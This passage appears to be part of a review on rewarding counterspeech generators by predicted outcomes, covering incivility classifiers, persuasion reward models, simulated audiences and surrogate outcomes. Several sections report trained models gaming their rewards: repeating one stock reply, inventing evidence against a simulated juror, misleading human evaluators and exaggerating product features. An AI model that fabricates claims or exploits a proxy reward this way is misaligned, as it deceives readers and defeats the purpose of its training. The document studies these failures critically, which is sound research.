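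Lee reported in a 2024 article that polite counterspeech did little in such communities. The article appears to describe an earlier version of this study. In the 2026 version, non-toxic counterspeech has the same two-point association with leaving when analysed separately. If both describe the same project, its conclusion about politeness depended on how the researchers ran the analysis.

### A score for what follows a reply

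To turn such records into a reward, researchers need a number for how well a conversation went. Yu, Blanco and Hong (2023), in *Hate Cannot Drive out Hate*, proposed one and calculated it for 34,115 replies to hateful comments on Reddit. The score is

S = αU − (1 − α)C

U measures uncivil behaviour after the reply. The researchers take the square root of the number of uncivil comments each person wrote, then add up the results. C is calculated the same way from civil comments. Because of the square root, four uncivil comments from four people count twice as much as four from one person. The weight α is 0.8, so one uncivil comment cancels out one civil comment from each of four people.

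The researchers labelled the highest-scoring quarter of replies "high" incivility (above 0.22), the lowest-scoring quarter "low" (−0.20 or below) and the rest "medium". The thread might continue in any of these ways after the woman's reply in the housing exchange.

| What follows her reply | U | C | S | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | Medium |
| One civil comment | 0 | 1 | −0.2 | Low |
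| One uncivil comment | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | High |
| Four insults from the man, and one civil comment each from three bystanders | 2 | 3 | 1.0 | High |
| One insult each from four people, and one civil comment each from three bystanders | 4 | 3 | 2.6 | High |

The score matches people's judgments of how uncivil a conversation is well. Two annotators compared pairs of threads and agreed on which was worse in 194 cases. The score matched their choice in 94 percent of those cases.

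The ranking fits the aims of counterspeech less well. On average, only 2.36 comments followed a reply, so a thread's level often depends on one or two of them. If the man is ashamed and says nothing more, the thread ranks below one in which somebody adds a single civil comment. That comment might support him, because a comment counts as civil if none of three classifiers flags it as hateful or abusive. "Good point, the council should house locals first" would probably pass and move the thread into the best category.

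Forecasting the level from the text was difficult. Yu and colleagues used RoBERTa, a small language model that researchers often adapt for classification. Given the hateful comment and the reply, it reached an average F1 of 0.52, compared with 0.32 for always guessing "medium". It did better when it only had to separate replies from the two ends of the scale, with an F1 of 0.75 for the top and bottom 5 percent and 0.66 for the top and bottom 20 percent.

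Some patterns the forecasting model could learn from would discourage replies that engage with an author. Replies that preceded very uncivil threads were longer and had more question marks, quotations, negations and uses of "you". These are signs of an argument, and they may be common because the thread was already heated. Yu and colleagues warn against reading them as causes, but a model trained on the forecast would still be rewarded for avoiding them, so the woman's question "What have you seen that makes you say this?" could lower her reply's score.

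A later paper, *Measuring and Forecasting Conversation Incivility* (2024), also takes into account prosocial behaviour in the thread. This describes the conversation more fully but doesn't remove the confounding.

### Training a generator on the forecast

In *Outcome-Constrained Large Language Models for Countering Hate Speech* (2024), Hong, Blanco and colleagues used such forecasts to train a generator. They began with Reddit conversations in which someone had answered a hateful comment with counterspeech, and labelled each one for two outcomes: the level of incivility, as defined above, and whether the person who wrote the hateful comment came back and, if so, whether the new comment was hateful.

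They then trained a RoBERTa classifier for each outcome. Each one takes a hateful comment and a reply and predicts one of three labels, which the researchers converted into points.

| Points | Incivility reward | Author-return reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Low | Returns without hate |
| 1 | Medium | Does not return |
| 0 | High | Returns with hate |

The researchers trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model, to reply to hateful comments, with the classifier's points as the reward. They used PPO with a KL penalty to keep the model near its starting point. They also tried three simpler methods: asking the model for a reply that would lead to a civil conversation, using the classifier for best-of-n selection, and fine-tuning the model on existing collections such as CONAN.

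The researchers didn't post any replies because they considered it difficult and arguably unethical. Instead, they applied the same classifiers to replies to 2,843 test examples. Two graduate assistants also read 50 replies from each of three methods and judged whether each reply was likely to stop the spread of hate and encourage constructive conversation.

| Source of the replies | Predicted to lead to low incivility | Judged effective by people |
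|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 23% | Not rated |
| Prompt asking for a civil conversation | 54% | Not rated |
| Reinforcement learning | 77% | 72% |
| Best of 10, with the civility prompt | 86% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on CONAN | 23% | 80% |
| Crowd workers | 27% | Not rated |

Reinforcement learning more than tripled the share of replies that the classifier predicted would lead to civil threads. Best-of-10 selection raised that share even more, without changing the model.

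### What the rise from 23 to 77 percent means

The 77 percent figure came from the same classifier that supplied the reward, as happened with CoARL. That classifier was also used in best-of-10 selection, both to choose the outputs and to measure how many succeeded. These figures show that both methods can produce text the classifier rates as successful.

A reply that satisfies the classifier won't necessarily lead to low incivility, because the classifier was often wrong on real conversations. Only 32 percent of the replies it labelled "low incivility" had led to low incivility, and it found only 27 percent of the replies that had. Overall, its labels were right 48 percent of the time, slightly less than the 49 percent it would have scored by always answering "medium".

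Hong and colleagues argue that the classifiers can still reliably tell which of two replies will lead to a better outcome, citing F1 scores of 0.66 to 0.75 from the earlier study. But those scores cover only replies from the ends of the scale, because the researchers had removed the difficult cases in the middle. Most of those replies also answered different comments, so the test didn't isolate the classifiers' ability to rank replies to the same comment.

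A rough calculation suggests that the real improvement might be only about 5 percentage points, compared with the 54 the classifier predicts. Suppose a quarter of replies really lead to low incivility, and the classifier is as accurate on generated text as on human text. Then 32 percent of the replies it labels "low" would have that outcome, and so would about 23 percent of the rest. If the share labelled "low" rises from 23 to 77 percent, the share that actually leads to low incivility rises from about 25 to 30 percent. Even this estimate is probably generous, because training favours replies that the classifier wrongly labels "low" and treats the classifier's correlations as causes.

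Human judges ranked the three rated methods in the reverse of the classifier's order. They rated replies from the model fine-tuned on CONAN highest, while the classifier scored them lowest. The classifier scored the prompted replies highest, but many of these were long essays or letters that nobody would plausibly post in a comment section. One had a title and began its introduction with "Hello fellow Redditors".

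The human ratings are weak evidence too. With 50 replies per method, the gap between 80 and 72 percent could easily be chance, though the gap between 80 and 54 percent is less likely to be. The two assistants initially agreed on effectiveness only 64 percent of the time. They were also guessing how strangers would react, so their answers measure perceived effectiveness. Since the two measures disagree, at least one is a poor guide to real outcomes, and both may be.

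The results for the second reward suggest that the classifiers gave higher scores to the same style. The model trained to produce civil threads was predicted to bring authors back without hate in 71 percent of cases, compared with 62 percent for the model trained specifically for that outcome.

### A model that repeats itself

In another version, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 on replies that crowd workers had written for the Reddit benchmark, then applied reinforcement learning with the incivility reward. The share of replies predicted to lead to low incivility rose from 11 to 30 percent.

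This model's replies barely varied in wording. Their type-token ratio, which is the number of different words in a set of texts divided by the total number of words, rounded to 0.00, compared with 0.09 for the crowd workers' replies. Every word the model used also appeared in the crowd workers' replies, whereas the version without the initial fine-tuning used 5,575 words that did not. The model's text-quality scores also barely differed between replies, which suggests that it was writing nearly the same thing under every comment.

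Neither the reward nor the quality measure detected that the model was sending the same reply to many people, because each scores one reply at a time. The average quality score was 0.80, higher than the crowd workers' 0.74, because the measure covers grammar, focus and repetition within a reply. The KL penalty did not prevent the repeated replies either. On a real platform, readers would soon recognise the stock message, and the records used to learn the reward contain no evidence of how they would react to seeing it everywhere.

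### Forecasting whether the author returns

Some of the same researchers later built ReEco, a larger dataset for predicting how hateful commenters react to counterspeech. *Echoes of Discord* (Song, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset, which contains 5,723 pairs of hateful comments and counterspeech from 42 Reddit communities. The hateful commenter returned without hate in 47 percent of the pairs, returned with more hate in 20 percent, and didn't return in 33 percent.

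These shares describe only threads that continued, because the researchers left out every reply that nobody had answered. They reasoned that such conversations may simply have run out, but the reply itself affects whether anyone answers. If the woman's comment ended the argument because the man had nothing left to say, ReEco would omit it. A forecaster trained on this collection therefore learns nothing about replies that end an exchange.

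The best model was a version of BERT, a relative of RoBERTa, that Song and colleagues had also trained on related tasks such as detecting personal attacks. Its score depended surprisingly little on which text it was given.

| Text given to the model | Average F1 for the three reactions |
|---|---|
| The hateful comment only | 0.73 |
| The counterspeech only | 0.74 |
| Both | 0.77 |
| None (always predicting a return without hate) | 0.31 |

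Most of the forecast's accuracy comes from information available before anyone replies. Adding the reply raises F1 by 0.04, and a reward can use only that gain, since the hateful comment is the same for every candidate reply. The counterspeech also predicts well by itself, but this may be partly because it reveals what it was answering, as in "Calling women that is disgusting."

Even 0.77 may be too high. The researchers also tested a two-stage version, in which one model predicts whether the author will return and a second predicts whether the return will be hateful. When tested alone, the first model recognised 87 percent of the authors who stayed away, but in the two-stage version it recognised only 26 percent, although its task was the same. The whole system's average F1 was 0.53. The best BERT model's averages are also consistent with a test set containing equal numbers of each reaction,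 although the real proportions are unequal. If the researchers tested it that way, the model would do worse on ordinary threads.

The same doubt applies to the comparison with language models. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.33 without training and 0.46 after fine-tuning, but the fine-tuned model's averages fit the real proportions, so its test may have been harder than BERT's. Llama 3.1 8B is also small by current standards, so its scores don't show how well the strongest models of late 2026 could forecast.

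Song and colleagues suggest that their data could improve counterspeech generators, but no generator published in 2025 or 2026 appears to use a forecast of authors' reactions as its training reward. *Counter with Evidence!*, for example, adapts a reply's tone to the category of hate and aims to match the constructive style of human-written replies. The context-aware systems in *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* do not predict what will follow a reply.

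### Predicting an outcome and causing it

A more accurate classifier would not be enough to fix a reward learned from records. In the 200 invented threads, abuse followed 28 percent of polite replies and 52 percent of rude ones. A classifier that sees only the reply can learn these percentages perfectly, and its forecasts will be right on average for new threads of the same kind. A generator trained on these forecasts will learn to be polite everywhere. If it then answers all 200 threads politely, its reward will rise, but 20 of the calm threads and 60 of the heated ones will turn abusive, the same total of 80 as before.

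Showing the classifier the hateful comment helps if the comment indicates how heated the thread is, but often it doesn't. The two people may have quarrelled the day before, or a moderator may have just warned everyone. The person who replied knew this and chose their words accordingly, so the wording of the reply is a clue to circumstances missing from the classifier's input. For example, people tend to write "Fair enough, have a good evening" when an argument is already ending well. A generator rewarded for predicted civility could learn to give the same reply to the man's comment about migrants, where it would concede his point.

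Better forecasting can make this problem worse, because a stronger model picks up subtler clues of this kind. The usual accuracy test won't expose it, because developers test on held-out records from the same data, in which people also chose their replies to suit the situation. Once a generator chooses the replies, that link between situation and reply no longer holds. The reward should measure how the outcomes of two possible replies in the same thread would differ, but a record contains only one of those outcomes. Random assignment can estimate the average difference. If a coin toss had decided which of the 200 threads received a polite reply, about 40 percent of the threads in each group would have turned abusive.

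## Training models on audience response

A language model usually writes two different replies when it answers the same message twice. The difference is random, so it doesn't depend on things researchers can't see, such as an old quarrel or a moderator's warning. Conversations between a model and many people can therefore supply better training data than Reddit records. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used such conversations to build a reward from changes in people's opinions. This is the nearest existing case to an outcome-grounded reward for counterspeech, although it dealt with political issues instead of hate.

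### A reward fitted to belief change

The project consisted of three survey experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Each participant rated their agreement, from 0 to 100, with statements about a political issue, and later rated the same statements again. In between, most talked with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular position. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect is the difference in final opinion between participants who had these conversations and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

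The researchers used 56,283 of the conversations to train a version of GPT-4o to predict how much a person's opinion would change, given the conversation so far. In later experiments, the system used this reward model to pick the highest-scoring of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn (20 in the last experiment), a method called best-of-n selection.

Hong and colleagues could score their counterspeech only with the classifiers that had supplied the reward. Hackenburg and colleagues tested their reward model on new people, randomly assigning them to a system with or without it. The reward model raised the persuasive effect of two open Meta models, with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, by an average of 2.32 points (p < 0.001). The smaller model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

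Commercial models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 gained much less. The reward model made no difference to them in one experiment and added 0.80 points in another. The researchers suggest that these models write more consistent replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. A developer who applied best-of-n selection to counterspeech from a current model might also see little gain.

The team also fine-tuned the open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. This added only 0.26 points, which could easily be chance. One possible reason is that some of these conversations succeeded because the participant was already open to change, rather than because of the replies the models learned to imitate.

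*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) found a benefit from fine-tuning on persuasive text. Average attitude change rose from 0.103 to 0.178, a difference of 0.30 SD. But the comparison model was trained only on conspiracy material, which may have left more room for improvement. The results did not support any of the study's other hypotheses. The researchers suggest that their preference training, which is related to DPO, may not have directly optimised persuasion.

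### More claims, fewer of them accurate

Hackenburg and colleagues also checked whether the models' claims were accurate. They used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 factual claims from the conversations, and a version with web search to rate each one's accuracy from 0 to 100. On a sample of messages, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81 percent of claims scored above 50, the team's threshold for counting a claim as accurate.

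| Change to the system | Persuasive effect | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the reward model to open models | +2.32 points | −2.22 points |
| Fine-tuning open models on persuasive conversations | +0.26 points, not significant | +4.89 points |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.50 points | −12.53 points |
| Telling the larger open model to use made-up information, instead of just facts and evidence | −0.73 points, not significant | −2.51 points |

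The researchers mainly attribute the gains in persuasion to information density, the number of checkable claims in a conversation. They randomly assigned the models different instructions, such as telling stories, appealing to people's moral values or presenting facts and evidence. Presenting facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.60 points compared with 8.34 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Across the instructions, each additional claim was associated with an increase in persuasion of about 0.30 points.

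Models were often less accurate when they made more claims. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to present facts and evidence, and 62 percent were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, and 78 percent were accurate. A model that has to keep producing facts may run out of well-established ones.

Information density probably explains only part of the reward model's effect. With it, the open models made 1.15 more claims per conversation, which at 0.30 points each would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points gained. The rest may have come from better-chosen facts or from something the researchers didn't measure. The 0.30 figure is also an uncertain estimate of the effect of one more claim, because the instructions changed more than the number of claims.

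Two results suggest that inaccuracy was a by-product of making more claims rather than the reason people changed their minds. Conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once the analysis controlled for the total number of claims. The model told to use made-up information was also no more persuasive than the same model told to use facts and evidence, but this test is weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.51 points.

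If inaccuracy is a by-product, developers could remove false claims without losing much persuasion. The debunking conversations of Costello and colleagues fit this, since they were persuasive and almost entirely accurate. But a reward for persuasion alone does not reward accuracy. In the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive, the effect averaged 15.9 points. These conversations contained an average of 22.1 claims, of which 29.7 percent were inaccurate, or roughly 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation. Across all conditions, the average was 5.6 claims, of which 16.0 percent were inaccurate, or roughly 0.9 per conversation.

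The reward model itself reduced accuracy only slightly, but the optimization pressure was also low. Choosing the best of 12 replies corresponds to a KL divergence of about 1.6 per reply, by the formula of Gao and colleagues. Reinforcement learning can move a model much further from its starting point.

### Training on a simulated audience

Reinforcement learning needs scores for many thousands of texts, and collecting those scores from people is slow and expensive. Some researchers therefore use language models to simulate the audience's responses.

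In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts about news articles, with instructions to stay faithful to the source material. A model wrote two versions for each product, candidate or article. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 characters, who each gave their thoughts and chose a version. The paper's sample characters include Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

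El and Zou compared two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model on the version that most characters preferred and discards the other. Text feedback does this and also trains the model to predict each character's thoughts about the two versions. The table shows the results for text feedback, which generally produced larger gains. A win rate of 50 percent means the simulated audience liked the trained and untrained models equally.

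| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained model | Problem measured | Texts with the problem, before and after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% → 1.27% | +40% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% → 2.60% | +14% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% → 7.23% | +27% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% → 6.41% | +26% |
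| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% → 4.79% | +189% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% → 5.53% | −29% |

The 189 percent increase means that about 49 of 1,024 posts contained disinformation after training, up from 17. For Llama, the number of social media posts with disinformation fell from about 80 to 57, even though the audience also came to prefer its posts. Rejection fine-tuning also reduced disinformation in Llama's posts, to 6.64 percent of them.

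GPT-4o flagged a text as "disinformation" only if it contained numbers that were not in the source material, which is an unusually narrow definition. One flagged post put the death toll of a bombing at 80 when the article gave at least 78. A true figure from another source would also count, but "Migrants take all the flats" would not, because it contains no number.

The results also depended on the simulated audience. When El and Zou replaced the characters with profiles listing age, sex, education, income and whether the person lived in a city, training still raised win rates. Misrepresentation and populist language still rose by an average of 18 and 19 percent, respectively. But election disinformation was unchanged on average, and social media disinformation fell in three of the four combinations of model and training method. The researchers repeated the checks on each model's texts but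 apparently not the training, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

To test whether the gains carried over to people, El and Zou showed participants pairs of sales pitches, one written by Llama before training and one after. Participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2 percent, close to its 55.9 percent win rate in the simulation. The choices came from only 38 people judging 49 products, so the evidence is weaker than the total suggests. Participants chose which pitch would make them more likely to buy but did not buy anything, so the simulated audience predicted perceived effectiveness, not a change in behaviour.

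### A simulated juror

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to change a simulated listener's beliefs. A small model played the prosecutor in cases tried at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913, and a larger one played a juror. Over three rounds, the prosecutor argued for conviction and the juror reported how likely it was to convict. The reward was the total change in that probability, plus a small bonus for using the right format. The prosecutor was supposed to use only evidence from a fixed list, which makes invented evidence easier to identify.

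Training made the prosecutor far more persuasive. When the juror began with a 10 percent probability of conviction, the 4-billion-parameter model raised it by an average of 49 percentage points before training and 86 after. The 8-billion-parameter model went from 37 to 86. Fabricated claims also rose, from about one per trial to more than six. After training against this juror, the smaller model gave false information in nearly every test trial, compared with 73 percent of trials after training against a juror that began at 50 percent. This is a concern for counterspeech aimed at people who post hate, who may be harder to persuade than most.

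Fabrication and some honest strategies, such as logical argument, were among those most strongly associated with a larger change in the juror's belief. By contrast, experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that inaccurate claims made conversations with people more persuasive. The tasks were very different, and both findings rest partly on correlations, but a simulated listener may also be easier to fool than a person. El and Zou point out that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise invented information.

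The trained prosecutor also used lines such as "I urge you to update your belief." That might work on a model that has to report a probability, but it would sound strange as a comment under a newspaper story about housing.

A developer can't rely on the trained model to catch its own fabrications, because the models became worse at recognising fabricated claims as training went on, even when asked outside the trial. Wei and colleagues found that training them to detect fabrications did not reliably make their persuasion more honest. The best balance came from combining instructions on acceptable strategies, a small amount of training on honest examples and a reward that penalised dishonest or coercive strategies.

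### Can a simulated audience stand in for a real one?

A model trained to persuade one simulated listener can also become more persuasive to others. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), models trained against a Llama model also became better at persuading models from two other families, Mistral and Qwen. But all three listeners are language models, and they may share weaknesses that people don't have.

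In *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, Jung and An (2026) compared models' predictions with what people did. They used records from Upworthy, a news site that randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same article and counted clicks. They gave Qwen3-8B pairs of headlines and asked which headline in each pair it would click.

| Model | Chose the headline that got more clicks |
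|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, asked | 53.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, asked | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on clicks from earlier experiments | 86.5% |

Training on measured behaviour therefore helped a small model more than replacing it with a much stronger one. Before training, Qwen3-8B favoured headlines phrased as questions, even though this phrasing reduced clicks. The headline pairs were fairly easy to judge because the researchers kept only those whose click rates clearly differed. When the model saw only text, the same approach predicted how long people watched videos only slightly better than chance.

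The result supports training models on how audiences behave, but it required thousands of randomized headline tests. No comparable archive of tests seems to exist for counterspeech. Clicks are also a poor measure of benefit, since people may click on a headline they dislike.

Making simulated people more realistic may not solve the problem. When Li and Ji simulated a climate experiment, how closely the models reproduced people's answers in a country was almost unrelated to how accurately they estimated the effects of messages there (a rank correlation of 0.10). A prompt that had the models reason through people's values, beliefs and norms gave the most accurate estimates of effects overall, but a developer choosing the prompt that produced the most realistic answers would not have picked it. Two other international experiments also showed no consistent link between realistic answers and accurate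 estimates of effects.

Simulating people who spread hate raises a further difficulty, because developers train chat models to avoid hateful behaviour. In *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents*, Huang (2026) used language models to simulate who would repost three hateful posts on the social network Bluesky. In a pilot, Huang told the models to play users with given profiles and decide whether to share a post. Many refused, and hateful posts spread far less than a harmless one, the opposite of what the simulation was supposed to show. The models refused less often when asked to predict the probability that such a user would share the post.

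A simulated author with the same problem could make counterspeech look much more effective than it is. If the model playing the man in the housing exchange tends to avoid insulting migrants, it may apologise after almost any reply, and training will then reward replies that would have no effect on the real man.

Huang's final simulation reproduced some features of the real reposts, including that nearly everyone who shared the hateful posts agreed with them. But Huang also examined three other hateful posts with more explicit content, and these spread in a different pattern and drew counterspeech from many people. A simulation that fits one kind of hateful post may therefore not fit another.

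Huang also simulated four ways for a platform to limit hate, such as delaying posts and attaching warning labels, but did not simulate counterspeech. In the simulation, warning labels made one hateful post spread 29 to 48 percent further and barely affected another. Huang presents these results as hypotheses for platforms to test, and it is sensible to treat a simulated audience's response to a reply the same way. Simulation could help researchers choose which replies to test on people, but a better simulated response is not enough to show that a reply works.

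### Approval now and judgement later

Real people can also give misleading feedback if they respond before they know whether a text is true or useful. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed this with an older model. The model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and evaluators had three minutes to decide whether it was right. After it was trained on a reward learned from human judgments, evaluators accepted its answers more often, but the answers were barely more accurate. With one version of the reward, evaluators accepted 65 percent of its wrong answers, up from 41 percent before training. The tactics it learned included cherry-picking and inventing supporting evidence.

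Someone reading a comment section has even less reason to check a claim. A bystander might warm to migrants after reading the made-up statistic that 94 percent of them work, then feel differently after learning it was false. *RLHS*, by Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), proposes collecting feedback after people have seen the consequences. The researchers trained one shopping chatbot on immediate ratings and another on ratings given after a simulated purchase showed whether the product met the customer's needs. A language model played the customers during training. The researchers then tested both chatbots in mock purchases with 200 people.

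| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the decision, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome, from 1 to 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied at first, so immediate ratings would have shown almost none of the difference. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings had learned to exaggerate, for example by claiming that televisions had a feature they lacked.

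Liang and colleagues argue that even imperfect simulated outcomes are enough for this method. The chatbot can't raise its score by distorting the outcome, because what it says about a television doesn't change whether the television has the feature. This argument doesn't apply to most effects of counterspeech. Whether the man posts again depends partly on the reply, so a model that simulates his behaviour has to take the reply as input. Training could then favour replies that exploit the simulation's mistakes.

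Hindsight could still help with honesty, because the truth of a claim about housing doesn't depend on how persuasive the reply is. Researchers could tell bystanders which claims in a reply were false, then measure their attitudes again. Basing the reward on this second measurement would give an invented statistic less credit if bystanders stopped believing it.

### Persuasion, honesty and harm

Developers could adapt the method of Hackenburg and colleagues to the housing exchange by showing bystanders different replies and measuring their warmth towards migrants before and after. A reward fitted to that change would not depend on raters' guesses about what persuades other people, so it would improve on the preference data behind most counterspeech generators. Developers would still need to test it on new readers, and it would reflect the responses of people who take surveys better than those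 of people who post hate.

Such a reward would not measure honesty. The invented statistic and the story about the two nurses would earn the same reward if each raised warmth by 2 points. Wei and colleagues' penalties suggest that developers can improve the balance, but developers still need a separate way to detect false claims.

Persuasive text can also change beliefs for the worse. Hackenburg and colleagues had models argue for both liberal and conservative positions, and their reward model scored persuasion in either direction. Someone could use the same method to train a model to convince readers that migrants take all the flats. The gain on an 8-billion-parameter model suggests that this would not require the most powerful systems.

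Even a lasting increase in warmth, achieved honestly, would be only indirect evidence about harm. A reply that describes migrants as helpless people who deserve pity might make readers feel warmer towards them but humiliate the nurse. The reward would reflect readers' warmth but not her reaction, unless someone also asked her how she felt.

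## What an outcome-grounded reward would require

A developer who wants to reward a model for reducing harm can't wait a year to find out whether the nurse feels safe in the town. Training needs a measurement within days or weeks, such as whether the man deletes his comment. Medical researchers face the same problem when they test cancer drugs. Survival takes years to observe, so they often measure tumour size instead. They call such a substitute a surrogate outcome, and they have found that it can mislead them about whether a treatment helps patients.

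### When an early measurement can replace a later one

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for surrogates in 1989. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, write it as

W ⊥ Y | S, X

W records whether a person received the treatment, Y is the long-term outcome, S is the surrogate, and X is the set of traits measured beforehand. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of". Once researchers know S and X, learning whether someone got the treatment should not help them predict Y.

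Suppose S is deletion and Y is the number of hateful posts over the next six months. Prentice's criteria would then require men who delete after a reply to post as much hate later as similar men who delete without one. That seems doubtful, because a man who deletes unprompted may regret what he wrote, while a man who deletes after a warning about his employer may only be frightened. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a checklist for planning medical trials, describes the criteria as conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

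In 2013 the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele showed that a strong association between surrogate and outcome doesn't guarantee that a treatment moves both in the same direction, as *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) recounts. A treatment can improve the surrogate and still make the outcome worse, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

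| | No reply | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Authors who deleted the post | 70 | 100 |
| Later hateful posts per author who deleted | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Later hateful posts per author who did not | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Later hateful posts per author, overall | 3.86 | 3.98 |

The reply leads 30 more people to delete, and people who delete go on to post about half as much hate as the rest. But it also annoys the 900 who leave their posts up, and they post enough extra hate to outweigh the gain. A reward for deletion would still favour this reply over silence.

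*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out the paradox. People with better surrogate values must tend to have better outcomes, the treatment must not worsen the surrogate at any level, and among people with the same surrogate value, those who got the treatment must not have worse outcomes than those who did not. The invented reply violates the third condition. Researchers can check that condition only by measuring the long-term outcome in people who got the reply, which the surrogate was meant to make unnecessary.

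### Combining several early measurements

One surrogate rarely captures everything a reply does, so Athey and colleagues combine several into a surrogate index:

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

The index is the long-term outcome that researchers would expect for a person with traits x and early measurements s. For the man in the housing exchange, s might include deletion, his hateful posts in the first week and the tone of his answer to the woman. Researchers fit the index to non-experimental data that include both early and late outcomes. They then compute it for everyone in a new experiment, and the difference between the groups' averages estimates the long-term effect.

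The method relies on three assumptions. Unconfoundedness means the groups in the experiment are comparable, which random assignment ensures. Surrogacy is Prentice's criterion applied to the whole set of early measurements. Comparability means early and late outcomes are related in the same way in both datasets. Athey and colleagues tested the index on a Californian job training programme. Data from the first six quarters were enough to estimate the programme's effect on employment over nine years, and the standard errors were 35 percent smaller than those of an estimate based on the actual nine-year outcome.

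In the invented table, an index fitted to authors who got no reply would predict 3.80 later posts per author in the reply group. That would be an improvement of 0.06, when the reply actually made things worse by 0.12. The early data could not reveal this error, because surrogacy has no testable implications when no dataset contains both the treatment and the long-term outcome. Unmeasured traits cause a further error. A man's temper affects how much he posts both this week and next spring, so an index may attribute a later improvement to a calm first week when his temper explains it. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that this kind of confounding makes surrogates overstate long-term effects.

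Athey and colleagues therefore recommend building a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies. Counterspeech has no such indices yet, since the longest field trial followed people for about two months. Researchers have in effect used an "autosurrogate", which takes the early effect on a metric, sometimes scaled by a fixed factor, as a forecast of the later effect on the same metric. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) describes this method in its account of technology companies. Treating a four-week drop in hateful posts as lasting amounts to setting the factor to 1. In Munger's study, the effect on slurs was undetectable after two months, so the right factor may be far lower.

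Developers use a reward to choose among replies, so they need to know how much they lose by choosing with a surrogate. *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules* (2025) calls this loss "surrogate regret". Suppose one reply prevents 0.4 hateful posts per author and raises deletion by 2 points, while another prevents 0.1 posts and raises deletion by 5 points. Developers who reward deletion would choose the second reply, and the regret would be 0.3 posts per author. If a surrogate exaggerated both replies' effects equally, the regret would be zero, because developers would still choose the better reply.

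A business application shows how much the choice of surrogate can matter. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared policies on a company's actual revenue after an 18-month wait. A policy based on a surrogate index detectably beat what the company was already doing, but one that optimised revenue over the first one to six months did not.

### Why training can break a valid surrogate

A surrogate that passes every check on existing replies can still fail once a model trains on it. Suppose nine in ten of the extra deletions that today's replies produce come from authors who reconsider, and one in ten from authors who get scared. Over the following months, those who reconsider each post 2 fewer hateful comments, and those who get scared each post 1 more from another account. Each extra deletion then means an average of 1.7 fewer hateful comments, so deletion looks like a good surrogate.

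A model rewarded for getting people to delete hateful comments may learn to use fear because it works more reliably than prompting reflection. If training reverses the proportions of deletions caused by fear and by reflection, each extra deletion brings 0.7 more hateful comments. The change would be undetectable from the reward because the deletion rate would keep rising throughout training.

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) writes the goal as G = M + ξ, where M is the proxy and ξ is the discrepancy between them, and represents optimisation by keeping only cases in which M exceeds a threshold m. In the strong form of the law, which does not apply to every proxy, the expected goal E[G | M > m] falls as m rises. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a proxy needs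 validation under the selection pressure it will guide, because a correlation in ordinary data is weak evidence about the cases that optimisation selects.

Medical statisticians have a related problem when they validate a surrogate in one trial and use it in another. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) estimates how likely a treatment is to improve the surrogate but harm the outcome if the relation between them has shifted by a limited amount from one trial to the next. Replies from before and after training resemble two such trials. But training selects for whatever raises the surrogate rather than shifting the relation at random, so a developer should expect a less favourable shift than a doctor would.

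### A trial that could supply the reward

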